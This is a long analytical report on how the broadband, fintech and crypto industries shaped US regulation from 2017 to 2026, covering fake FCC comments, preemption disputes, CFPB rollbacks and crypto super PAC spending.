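The proposed repeal drew a record of more than 22 million public comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to a New York Attorney General's investigation reported by the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021). About 8.5 million of the fakes, or nearly 40% of all comments, came from a $4.2 million campaign funded by the broadband industry. Its organizers ran it through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Charter, Comcast and CenturyLink.

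The money went to "lead generators", marketing firms that collect people's contact details. The firms were supposed to attract visitors to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes and ask them to sign a comment supporting repeal. According to findings quoted by Common Dreams (2021), nearly all of them made up the responses instead. They submitted comments under real people's names without their consent. The campaign also produced half a million letters to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*.

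The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies took part in the fraud or knew of it directly, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). But the companies had paid for comments in bulk through intermediaries while hiding their own role. There were also fake comments in favor of net neutrality, including about 7.7 million from one college student who used software to invent names and addresses. He was not working for an industry, and his comments cost almost nothing.

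The campaign probably did not change the result. Agencies do not decide by counting comments, and Pai had made up his mind long before the comment period opened. The investigators thought the industry wanted the comments as "cover" for the repeal, and cover is useful mainly when officials already intend to act. The campaign is therefore strong evidence of what the industry was willing to fund, but it does little to show that the funding caused the repeal. It did ruin the docket as a measure of public opinion, since more than three-quarters of the comments were fake.

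### California's law and the limits of preemption

California responded to the repeal by passing its own net neutrality law in 2018. A committee chairman, Miguel Santiago, had weakened the bill by removing its limits on zero rating, the practice of exempting a carrier's own content from data caps. After activists raised money for a billboard to shame him, he and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, agreed to restore most of what he had removed, as Above the Law (2018) reported. The Trump administration and four trade associations sued as soon as the bill became law.

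The FCC had tried to prevent such laws by declaring in its repeal order that states could not adopt rules of the kind it was abolishing. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down that declaration. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, requires federal authority over the subject. The FCC had given up its authority to impose net neutrality when it moved broadband to Title I, so it could not stop the states from imposing it.

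In the California case, the industry argued that the state law still conflicted with the federal policy of light regulation. It relied on a 1978 Supreme Court ruling about oil tankers in Puget Sound. Federal officials had chosen not to ban large tankers there, and the Court held that this choice prevented Washington State from banning them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison in January 2022 because the officials in the tanker case had the power to impose a ban, while the FCC no longer had the power to impose net neutrality.

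The court had only refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit continued, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) pointed out. But the industry failed to get a rehearing and dropped the case that spring without going to the Supreme Court. The federal government had already withdrawn from the case after the 2020 election, so a change of administration also helped California. AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from data caps once California could enforce the law, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* by van Schewick (2026), a Stanford law professor and longtime advocate of the law.

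The carriers' victory in the Sixth Circuit made state broadband laws even safer from federal preemption. The carriers had won freedom from federal regulation by arguing that broadband is an information service, but that classification also left them exposed to state regulation. The Congressional Research Service reasons that the FCC probably cannot preempt state rules on broadband if it is an information service.

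The second Trump administration then used federal grants to restrict state broadband rules, a method it has also tried against state AI laws. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021, has about $42 billion for connecting places without fast internet. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which distributes the money, added a clause known as Condition 50. It bars a state that takes BEAD money from enforcing net neutrality or price rules against any carrier that receives a share (NTIA, 2025). The restriction covers the carrier's service everywhere in the state, including areas BEAD does not fund, and lasts until ten years after the year in which the grant closes. Each state must also write the promise into its contracts with carriers so that the carriers can enforce it themselves.

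NTIA argues that such laws raise costs and could cause carriers to default on their BEAD projects, and it cites a study that found less investment in fiber networks in countries with net neutrality rules. This argument supports concern about expensive rural projects much more than it supports protecting Comcast or AT&T from state law in Los Angeles. The condition gives the carriers much of what they failed to win in court, but it also fits what Republican officials have said about these laws since 2017, so it is weak evidence of who asked for it.

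The threat seems to have worked before the terms existed. In 2025 a California legislator, Tasha Boerner, withdrew a bill to require cheap broadband plans and said federal officials had told her the bill would cost the state its BEAD money. Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California* called the explanation alarming, partly because of what the 2021 law says.

California's award is $1.42 billion, for about 270,000 homes and businesses. By van Schewick's count, Condition 50 would shield three of the state's four major home internet providers and two of its three major wireless carriers for 14 years. On November 2, 2026, the state accepted the money but reserved the right to challenge the condition (The Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026). Its utilities commission wrote that taking a grant did not release it from its legal duties, and that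 it would sign contracts with carriers only if the disagreements were resolved. NTIA replied that the award terms were the entire agreement. California still has its net neutrality law, but the state and the federal government disagree about whether the state may enforce it against most of its largest carriers.

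## Fintech firms, bank charters and the consumer finance bureau, 2016 to 2026

Financial technology (fintech) firms lend or move money through apps and websites. Unlike broadband carriers, which had to fight the states only after freeing themselves from federal regulation, fintech firms had trouble with the states from the start. A company that lends nationwide without a bank charter needs a license from almost every state and must obey each state's cap on interest rates. Fintech firms therefore wanted one federal license in place of about fifty state ones. They also wanted lighter rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis.

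### A national charter with no takers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. A national bank answers mainly to federal regulators. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, it can charge customers in every state the interest rate its home state allows.

In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's first victory, Comptroller Thomas Curry, an Obama appointee, proposed a version of this charter for fintech firms that take no deposits. It was meant to give companies that faced widely differing state rules a uniform federal standard, according to Mondaq. LexisNexis (2018) thought it far from certain that Joseph Otting, the former bank executive Trump chose as comptroller, would finish the plan. But on July 31, 2018, the OCC (2018) announced that it would accept applications. The Treasury Department had published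 a report endorsing the idea hours earlier, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Begins Accepting Applications for FinTech Charters* (2018). Since officials of both parties supported the charter, the change of president does little to explain it.

State regulators saw the charter as a threat to their consumer laws and argued that it was illegal. The National Bank Act lets the OCC charter companies for the "business of banking", and the regulators said that a company that takes no deposits is not in that business. The OCC replied that lending money or paying checks was enough.

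The Conference of State Bank Supervisors and New York's Department of Financial Services both sued the OCC in 2017. Judges dismissed both cases because the OCC had not yet decided to grant any charters. New York sued again in 2018, before any company had applied, according to McGuireWoods' *OCC's Fintech Charter Survives After Reversal in the Second Circuit* (2021). In 2019 a federal judge ruled in New York's favor, holding that banking requires deposits, and blocked the charter nationwide.

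The Second Circuit reversed that decision in June 2021. It found New York's fears too speculative because the OCC had not yet issued a charter, according to Bloomberg Tax's *National Charter for Fintech Lenders Revived by Second Circuit* (2021). The court did not decide whether a bank must take deposits, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Orders Dismissal for Lack of Standing*. By then a court had again dismissed a case from the state supervisors as premature, their second, and they had filed a third over an application from Figure Technologies, an online lender that wanted a national charter without federal deposit insurance. Figure then added the insurance to its application, and the supervisors dropped the suit in early 2022.

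Any company that took the charter would have risked a lawsuit. Jones Day's *OCC Victory in Second Circuit Not a Clear Victory for Fintech Charters* (2021) warned applicants that no court had settled the OCC's authority and that state regulators would probably challenge any charter it granted. The states never won a lasting judgment, but several years of uncertainty had much the same effect. The charter was also less useful than it first appeared. A company without insured deposits has no cheap source of money to lend, and it had no guarantee of an account at the Federal Reserve, which a bank needs to make payments directly. Fintech firms had safer options. Varo obtained a full national bank charter in 2020, LendingClub and SoFi bought small banks, and many lenders worked through a partner bank.

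The OCC has since turned to an older license, the national trust charter, which also requires no insured deposits. In December 2025 it conditionally approved five such charters for digital-asset businesses, including Circle and Ripple.

### A comptroller from Coinbase

Brian Brooks was chief legal officer of Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, until he joined the OCC in the spring of 2020. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who had worked with Brooks at OneWest Bank, made him first deputy comptroller. When Otting left that May, Brooks became acting comptroller without a Senate hearing. President Trump nominated him for a full term after losing the 2020 election, but the Senate never voted, and Brooks left office in January 2021. That May he became chief executive of Binance.US, another crypto exchange. He resigned in August, citing differences over strategy.

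Under Brooks, the OCC issued letters on what national banks could do with crypto. The letters were guidance, so his successors could easily change them.

| Date | Acting comptroller | What the letter did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | Brian Brooks | Let banks hold crypto for customers |
| September 2020 | Brian Brooks | Let banks hold the cash reserves behind stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) |
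| January 2021 | Brian Brooks | Let banks use stablecoins and blockchain networks for payments |
| November 2021 | Michael Hsu | Required banks to get the OCC's written approval before doing any of this |
| March 2025 | Rodney Hood | Withdrew the approval requirement |

The banking statutes these letters relied on did not change between 2020 and March 2025. Hsu did not declare the activities illegal, but banks had to ask their supervisors first, which may have discouraged them, and few went ahead. The Senate had not confirmed any of the three officials as comptroller.

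The letters served Coinbase's interests only in part, although Brooks's career is an obvious reason to suspect he was helping his old industry. Coinbase ran a large business holding crypto for institutions, and the July 2020 letter allowed every national bank to compete with it. The September letter was more useful to the company, which had founded a stablecoin venture with Circle. Brooks had also argued publicly for bringing crypto into the banking system, and officials may have hired him for those views. The letters therefore look more like the work of a believer in crypto than a favor to one employer, though the difference hardly mattered to the industry as a whole.

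Jonathan Gould, the OCC lawyer who signed the Brooks-era letters, later worked for Bitfury, a crypto company that Brooks also led for a time. The Senate confirmed Gould as comptroller in July 2025. That month Congress wrote part of the letters' content into a stablecoin law, which a later comptroller cannot withdraw.

### The true lender rule

Many fintech lenders avoid state interest caps by lending through a partner bank. Suppose a borrower lives in a state that caps interest at 36%. A fintech firm finds the borrower and designs the loan, but a bank in Utah, which has no such cap, issues it at 100% interest and sells it to the fintech firm two days later. If the bank is the lender, the loan is legal. But some courts looked beyond which company the paperwork named as the lender and asked which one took most of the risk and profit. If that was the fintech firm, it was the "true lender", and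 the cap in the borrower's state applied.

In October 2020, a week before the election, the OCC under Brooks issued a rule to settle the question in the industry's favor. A national bank would count as the lender if the loan agreement named it as such or if it funded the loan. The OCC had proposed the rule in July, about 100 days earlier. Supporters said clear rules would make credit easier to get. Consumer groups and many state attorneys general called the arrangement "rent-a-bank" and said it would spread loans at triple-digit interest rates.

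Although the OCC moved quickly, it finished the rule too late to protect it from repeal under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). Democrats won the White House and narrow control of the Senate. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the rule in May 2021, with three Republicans in favor. The House agreed, 218 to 208, and President Biden signed the resolution on June 30.

A related OCC rule survived. It provided that an interest rate that is legal when a bank makes a loan remains legal after the bank sells the loan. The CRA lets a new Congress cancel rules from the last months of a presidency, whether they favor an industry or restrict it, but the OCC had finished this rule too early for that, at the end of May 2020. A federal judge upheld it in 2022.

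The Congressional Review Act now bars the OCC from issuing a substantially similar true lender rule, even under a comptroller who wants one. Courts and states therefore still decide who the true lender is, and states including Illinois and Maine have written their own tests into law.

### Payday loans and payment apps

Policy can change especially fast at the CFPB because one director runs it, and since a 2020 Supreme Court decision the president has been able to fire that director at will. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. One of them had applied some credit card protections to "buy now, pay later" loans, a fintech product.

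The bureau's 2017 rule on payday loans was more durable. Both storefront and online lenders offer these small, short-term loans, often at annual rates of several hundred percent. The rule's two main parts required lenders to check that a borrower could afford to repay and, after two failed attempts to withdraw money from a borrower's account, to get new permission before trying again. Mick Mulvaney, President Trump's acting director, announced in January 2018 that the bureau would reconsider the rule. His successor, Kathy Kraninger, repealed the affordability check in July 2020 but kept the limit on withdrawals.

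The bureau justified the repeal by saying that the 2017 rule relied too heavily on a few studies. But in an internal memo that The New York Times reported in 2020, Jonathan Lanning, an economist at the bureau, wrote that political appointees had pressed the staff to play down the harm that repeal would do to borrowers. If he was right, the bureau's objection to the evidence was partly a pretext. The memo does not show that lenders asked for the pressure, though they had given Mulvaney tens of thousands of dollars when he was in Congress. Mulvaney had also once called the bureau a "sick, sad" joke, and Republicans had opposed it since its creation.

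The withdrawal limit took effect on March 30, 2025, after years in court. Lenders had failed to defeat this part of the rule in the Supreme Court, but they got much of what they wanted two days before it took effect, when the bureau announced that it would not make enforcement a priority.

In November 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that let it examine the records and systems of nonbank companies whose payment apps handled more than 50 million consumer payments a year. The bureau expected seven companies to qualify. Banks of any size were already subject to regular examinations. The rule imposed no new duties toward customers, but examiners can find violations that customers never notice.

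Two technology trade groups sued over the rule in January 2025. Banks had generally supported examining their new competitors, so the dispute was between industries as well as parties. Congress canceled the rule under the CRA, by 51 votes to 47 in the Senate and 219 to 211 in the House, and President Trump signed the resolution on May 9, 2025. The bureau can still sue any payment app that breaks the law, but it can no longer use this rule to examine the largest apps, and the CRA prevents a later director from adopting a similar rule.

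Elon Musk's company X, a possible beneficiary with unusually close ties to the administration, was preparing a payment service when members of his government cost-cutting team entered the CFPB in February 2025. This was a serious conflict of interest at the bureau, but it explains less about the vote in Congress, where Republicans were already looking for Biden-era rules to cancel.

### An agency without most of its work

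Congress created the CFPB by statute, so only Congress can abolish it. In February 2025 the administration tried to shut down its operations. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting head, closed its headquarters and ordered employees to stop nearly all work. The employees' union sued, and a federal judge blocked mass layoffs in March. In April the administration sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees, and the judge blocked those dismissals too.

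The case then went back and forth on appeal for more than a year. In March 2026 the Justice Department proposed a smaller cut. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) puts it at about two-thirds of the workforce, and Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* at about half of the remaining employees. On June 19, 2026, the appeals court returned the case to the trial judge but refused to let the layoffs begin. By then the administration had announced plans to move all staff to Washington, which Reuters expected to cause resignations.

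In July the bureau and the union agreed to freeze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and the judge made the agreement binding, according to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026). President Trump had already nominated Brian Johnson, who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term and is now an executive at Capital One. The bureau had sued Capital One in January 2025 over interest on savings accounts and dropped the case with prejudice six weeks later. The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the full Senate to confirm him in a December letter, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026).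 If the Senate confirms him, the freeze ends and he can decide whether to resume the layoffs.

The administration also tried to cut off the bureau's funding. The CFPB gets its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills, and officials argued that it could take no money while the Fed was running losses. In September 2026 a third federal judge rejected the attempt as unlawful and unconstitutional, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026). Congress, however, cut the bureau's maximum funding nearly in half in 2025, and a House Republican bill would also change the bureau's powers to write rules, examine companies and bring cases, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026).

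The lawsuits saved jobs at the bureau but did not restore its work. Sweet reported in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) that the bureau had been largely inoperable under Vought and had spent much of its effort undoing earlier policies. A judge can stop an agency from firing its employees much more easily than she can make its leaders open investigations.

Technology investors had campaigned against the bureau before the cuts. In November 2024, Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm had backed an online lender that the CFPB sued, accused the bureau on a popular podcast of terrorizing new financial companies. Musk called for abolishing the bureau the next day. But most Republicans in Congress had voted against creating it in 2010, and Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration to which Vought contributed, also called for abolishing it. The investors may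 have made the bureau a higher-priority target, but they did not need to persuade Vought.

### Banks against fintech firms over customer data

Fintech firms still needed the CFPB for one thing, access to customers' bank account data. Budgeting apps and online lenders often rely on this data, which they usually get through intermediaries called data aggregators, such as Plaid. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. In October 2024 the bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share the data free of charge, at the customer's request, with companies the customer had authorized.

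Forcht Bank, a Kentucky lender, and two bankers' associations sued the same day. They argued that the statute gave the right to consumers, not to companies acting for them, and that free access made banks pay for their competitors' products. In May 2025 the CFPB's new leaders sided with the banks and asked the court to strike the rule down. A fintech trade association intervened to defend it.

The bureau changed its position again that summer. JPMorgan Chase told aggregators in July that it planned to charge them for data, and fintech and crypto executives appealed to the White House. On July 29 the bureau asked the court to pause the case so it could rewrite the rule instead of losing it. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying by aggregators and fintech groups may have been part of the reason. The court later barred the bureau from enforcing the old rule during the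 rewrite.

This reversal is the strongest evidence of industry influence in the fintech case. The same officials changed their position within about two months, with no election or court ruling in between, so neither voters nor a newly discovered legal flaw easily explains the timing. JPMorgan's announcement did give the officials new evidence of what banks might do without a rule, but fintech firms brought the announcement to the president's attention and asked him to act.

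They gained another chance to win, and the outcome is still open. In August 2025, the CFPB reopened the rule with *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), asking who may request data on a customer's behalf, who should pay, and how to protect security and privacy. It also planned to extend the compliance deadlines, according to DLA Piper's *A revamped CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025). The bureau has since leaned toward the banks on fees, as PYMNTS reported in *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees*.

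By August 2026 the bureau had sent a draft open banking proposal to the White House for review, one of the last steps before publication, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). The text was not yet public. One option under consideration would let banks charge for data access after a certain number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts expect either the banks or the fintech firms to sue, depending on the fees, according to Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

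## Crypto from the 2024 election to new federal law

Fintech lenders had an accepted legal status and wanted a better one, but in 2023 the largest US crypto companies could not be sure that their main business was legal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, held that most crypto tokens were securities and that the companies trading them were running unregistered exchanges. By 2025, the SEC had dropped its biggest crypto cases and Congress had passed a law the industry wanted.

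### What the companies stood to lose

The dispute depended on a 1946 Supreme Court test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, under which people are buying a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Anyone who sells securities to the public must generally register them and publish financial information, and an exchange that lists them must register too. The companies replied that a token traded between strangers online comes with no promise from anyone and is more like gold or wheat. That would put it under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency that regulates derivatives and has little power over ordinary commodity sales. The companies also complained, with some justification, that the SEC was making policy through lawsuits instead of writing rules for crypto.

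The industry had little goodwill to draw on. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving a 25-year sentence for an $8 billion fraud. The collapse set off runs on other crypto firms and made the industry "politically radioactive", according to *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Public Citizen, an advocacy group hostile to the industry, puts Bankman-Fried's disclosed political spending before the 2022 election at more than $40 million, mostly for Democrats (*Cryptobros United*). He later said he had spent about as much on Republicans through groups that hide their donors. Prosecutors accused him of making illegal contributions to both parties but later dropped that charge. He had also lobbied for a bill to give the CFTC more power over crypto, but the bill died after FTX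 failed.

The SEC sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in June 2023 and Coinbase the next day. It sued another exchange, Kraken, that November. Gary Gensler, President Biden's SEC chairman, became the industry's main enemy, though the SEC had already sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, in December 2020 under President Trump's first-term chairman.

### Fairshake's 2024 campaign

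Fairshake, a super PAC devoted to crypto policy, registered in March 2023, four months after FTX failed. LPE Project's *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* remarked that the industry seemed to have hired better campaign finance lawyers since Bankman-Fried's time, because companies now gave mostly through super PACs, which is legal. Fairshake worked with two affiliated super PACs, Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats.

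Published fundraising totals for the group differ, partly because its three committees moved money among themselves and a simple sum counts some dollars twice. Their spending on races is easier to establish. The Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s *PAC Table 3a* (2025) lists $57.8 million for Defend American Jobs, $40.7 million for Fairshake itself and $34.5 million for Protect Progress. The total of $133 million was about 5% of the $2.72 billion that all super PACs spent on the 2024 elections, according to a wider FEC summary (2025). Committees focused on one candidate or on party control of Congress spent most of that $2.72 billion, so $133 million was a very large sum for a single industry's agenda.

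Fairshake's money came from very few donors. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a tracker that uses FEC filings, shows that it had raised $162.5 million by late October 2024. Coinbase and its staff gave $46.5 million, Ripple gave $45 million, and the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $44 million. Together, that was 83% of the total. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in both Coinbase and Ripple. Mancur Olson's point about a few firms with a lot to gain fits this case closely. By May 2024, four of the eight corporate donors had settled SEC charges or were fighting them, according to Public Citizen. The SEC was then asking a judge to fine Ripple nearly $2 billion, more than 40 times what the company gave Fairshake.

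Coinbase also gave $500,000 each to super PACs aligned with the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending*. This suggests that the company was not mainly trying to help one party win.

Coinbase made its largest gift to the super PAC Fairshake, $25 million, on May 30, 2024, according to filings, the day before President Biden vetoed a resolution the industry wanted. Fortune's *Coinbase donates 25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024) described the gift as coming days after the veto, which made it look like retaliation. Biden had threatened the veto weeks earlier, so the threat could have played a part. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million the same day as Coinbase, and Ripple had given $25 million two weeks before, which suggests a planned round of fundraising.

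Fairshake's group spent money in 65 congressional races, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). In one of the first, California's Democratic Senate primary in March 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter, who favored strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto. A crypto advocate told Mueller that the group wanted to build a "mystique" so that politicians would never dare cross it. In Maryland, both leading candidates in the Democratic Senate primary declared themselves pro-crypto after Fairshake promised to spend there, though neither had said much about crypto before.

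Fairshake's record is less impressive than it looks, because a donor that backs favorites will win most of its races whether or not its money matters. In 61 of the 65 races, money also came from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC (the American Israel Public Affairs Committee), its employees or its super PAC. Two people who knew of Fairshake's discussions told Mueller that it had followed AIPAC into races, and one said the purpose was to get headlines from likely wins. Fairshake's spokesman denied this. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, so a large overlap was likely anyway.

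Hardly any of the money went toward persuading voters about crypto. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) reviewed 59 of the group's ads from September and October and found no mention of cryptocurrency or blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind it. The ads were about inflation, immigration, health care and China, and one for Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, promised secure borders. A campaign consultant told Axios that this was sophisticated, because at election time an industry wants its allies to win and doesn't need to explain its legislative goals. The industry was also unpopular. In a Pew survey quoted by Public Citizen, about three-quarters of Americans who had heard of cryptocurrencies did not trust them to be safe and reliable.

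The ads' silence on crypto weakens the later claim that voters had asked for the policy changes. Few people who saw an ad about the border could have known that they were being asked to help choose a financial regulator. A presidential candidate had openly promised the changes, but most of the congressional campaigns that the crypto industry funded gave no mandate on crypto.

### Ohio

Nearly a third of the money went to one race. Defend American Jobs spent $40,134,927 to support Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, according to Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election*. Axios' *Bernie Moreno’s crypto dream in the Ohio Senate race* (2024) reported that by late September the group had outspent the next biggest ad buyer by $10.5 million over six weeks. Moreno had founded a company that put car titles on a blockchain. His opponent, the Democratic incumbent Sherrod Brown,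 chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had called crypto tokens "speculative products run by reckless companies".

Brown lost by just over 3.5 percentage points. Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chairman, told an industry conference, "Literally, the [crypto] industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate." Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told the Associated Press that the race showed it was "politically unpopular to be anti-crypto", according to The Land's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*.

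Armstrong's conclusion doesn't follow, since the ads were about other things. Scott's is possible, because fewer than 2% of voters would have had to switch from Brown to Moreno to produce that margin, and $40 million of ads might have persuaded that many. But Ohio had become a difficult state for any Democrat. Bricker Graydon's *2024 General Election Results and Analysis* puts Trump's lead over Kamala Harris there at about 11 points in the early count, so Brown did much better than Harris.

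Montana's Senate race is a rough comparison for Ohio's. Its Democratic senator, Jon Tester, had said of crypto, "I see no reason why this stuff should exist." Fairshake had named Montana as a possible target but stayed out of the race after Tester voted with the industry in May 2024. He still lost by about seven points. His loss shows that a Democratic incumbent in a state Trump carried easily could lose that year without crypto money spent against him, but Montana is more Republican than Ohio, so it doesn't show that Brown would have lost too.

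The Ohio result also did not decide who controlled the Senate. Republicans won 53 seats and would still have had a majority with 52, so Brown would have lost his chairmanship even if he had won. The race probably mattered most as a warning to other senators, who only had to believe that the money had beaten him for the warning to work.

### Gifts, meetings and appointments

Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021. In July 2024 he told a bitcoin conference in Nashville that he would fire SEC chair Gary Gensler on his first day in office. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the change to crypto billionaires and companies that joined his campaign early that year. The timing is good evidence that the industry influenced Trump, because he reversed himself after it began to court him. It is much weaker evidence that the industry influenced Republicans in Congress, many of whom had criticized the SEC's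 approach for years. Trump's promise was also public, so voters who cared about crypto could hear it.

After the election, Armstrong met Trump, reportedly to discuss appointments, and Ripple's chief executive dined with him at Mar-a-Lago. Trump's inauguration raised a record $239 million, including about $4.9 million from Ripple, $2 million from the trading app Robinhood, and $1 million each from Coinbase, Kraken and the stablecoin issuer Circle. The SEC was suing three of these five companies at the time.

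In December 2024 Trump chose Paul Atkins to lead the SEC. Atkins had been a commissioner under George W. Bush and then a consultant who advised the crypto industry. He is an obvious example of the revolving door, but the agency dropped several of its main crypto cases before he took office in April 2025. Mark Uyeda, the acting chairman, and Hester Peirce, who led a new crypto task force, made most of those decisions. Both were Republican commissioners who had publicly objected to Gensler's approach for years, and they did not need direction from the industry to change it once he resigned on inauguration day.

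Trump's first pick to chair the CFTC, Brian Quintenz, did not get the job. Quintenz, a former CFTC commissioner, was head of policy at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund. In July 2025 the White House asked the Senate Agriculture Committee to pause a planned vote on him. Tyler Winklevoss, a major Trump donor, had asked the White House for the delay, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Is Pulling Quintenz’s Nomination for CFTC Chair*. He and his twin brother, Cameron, own the exchange Gemini, which had paid the CFTC $5 million in January to settle a lawsuit. The brothers had also given Fairshake about $5 million.

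In September, Quintenz published private messages he had exchanged with Tyler Winklevoss. He wrote that they showed what the brothers had wanted from him and what he had refused to promise, and suggested that the president "might have been misled". The White House withdrew his nomination soon afterward. By then, the news site NOTUS reported, the five-member CFTC had only one commissioner, just as the administration wanted to give the agency a bigger role. Trump then chose Michael Selig, a lawyer on the SEC's crypto task force, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

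This reversal is hard to explain without the two donors. Trump had chosen Quintenz himself, and no election, court ruling or change of policy came between the nomination and the pause. But the reversal shows the influence of two wealthy men more than that of the crypto industry, which would have had a sympathetic chairman either way. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest funders, and several crypto trade groups had supported Quintenz.

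### The reversals

The industry gained something from nearly every form of federal policy within seven months of the inauguration.

| Policy | How it changed | Date | Can a later administration restore it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC custody bulletin (SAB 121) | SEC withdrew its guidance | January 23, 2025 | Yes, quickly |
| SEC v. Coinbase | SEC dropped the case with prejudice | February 27, 2025 | No, not the same claims |
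| Justice Department crypto unit | Department memo disbanded it | April 7, 2025 | Yes, quickly |
| Tax reporting by decentralized exchanges | Congress canceled the rule under the CRA | April 10, 2025 | Not without a new law |
| SEC v. Binance | SEC dropped the case with prejudice | May 29, 2025 | No, not the same claims |
| Stablecoins | GENIUS Act became law | July 18, 2025 | Congress would have to change the law |
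| SEC v. Ripple | Both sides dropped their appeals | August 7, 2025 | No, the judgment is final |
| Division of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC | House passed a bill, and the Senate blocked it | July 17, 2025, and September 15, 2026 | Not yet law |

Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, which the SEC's staff issued in March 2022, kept most banks from holding crypto for customers. A bank that held $1 billion of a client's bitcoin had to record a $1 billion liability and a matching asset on its own balance sheet, which it does not do for a client's stocks. Banks must keep capital in proportion to their assets, so the service became too expensive to offer. The staff reasoned that a custodian might lose the coins to a hacker, or that customers might not get them back if it went bankrupt. That concern looked reasonable after FTX collapsed. But the staff had issued the bulletin without asking for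 comments, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that it was a rule the SEC should have sent to Congress.

Because of that finding, Congress could use the Congressional Review Act (CRA) against the bulletin in May 2024, while Biden was still president. The Senate voted 60 to 38 to cancel it. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* lists 11 members of the Democratic caucus who voted yes, including Tester and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Biden's veto kept the bulletin in place for eight months, until the SEC withdrew it three days after he left office.

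The Coinbase case ended without a fine or any promise to change. In the Ripple case, by contrast, a judge had ruled in 2023 that the company broke the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions, but not when it sold XRP to the public through exchanges. In 2024 she fined Ripple $125 million, a small fraction of what the SEC had asked for. The SEC appealed the part it had lost, then dropped the appeal under its new leaders. Ripple still had to pay the fine, so the SEC kept more from that case than from its cases against Coinbase or Binance.

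Binance had separately pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking money-laundering laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Prosecutors in that case worked with the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, which the Justice Department set up in 2021. The memo that disbanded the team told prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate crypto and focus on people who defraud investors or use crypto for crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking.

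The tax rule came from a 2021 law that required crypto brokers to report their customers' sales to the Internal Revenue Service, as stockbrokers do. On December 30, 2024, the Biden administration published a version covering decentralized exchanges, where people trade through software and no company holds their money. This was far too late to protect the rule from repeal under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). The industry objected that the people running these exchanges' websites could not comply because they often don't know who their users are. The objection was reasonable, and many Democrats accepted it. Congress repealed the rule by 292 to 132 in the House and 70 to 28 in the Senate. Sellers still owe the same tax, but the government will find it harder to tell who has not paid.

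### One law passed and one blocked

The GENIUS Act gave the industry a federal license for issuing stablecoins, which no agency could do. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens. It must publish a monthly account of these reserves, follow anti-money-laundering rules and repay holders ahead of other creditors if it fails. The law takes effect no later than January 2027.

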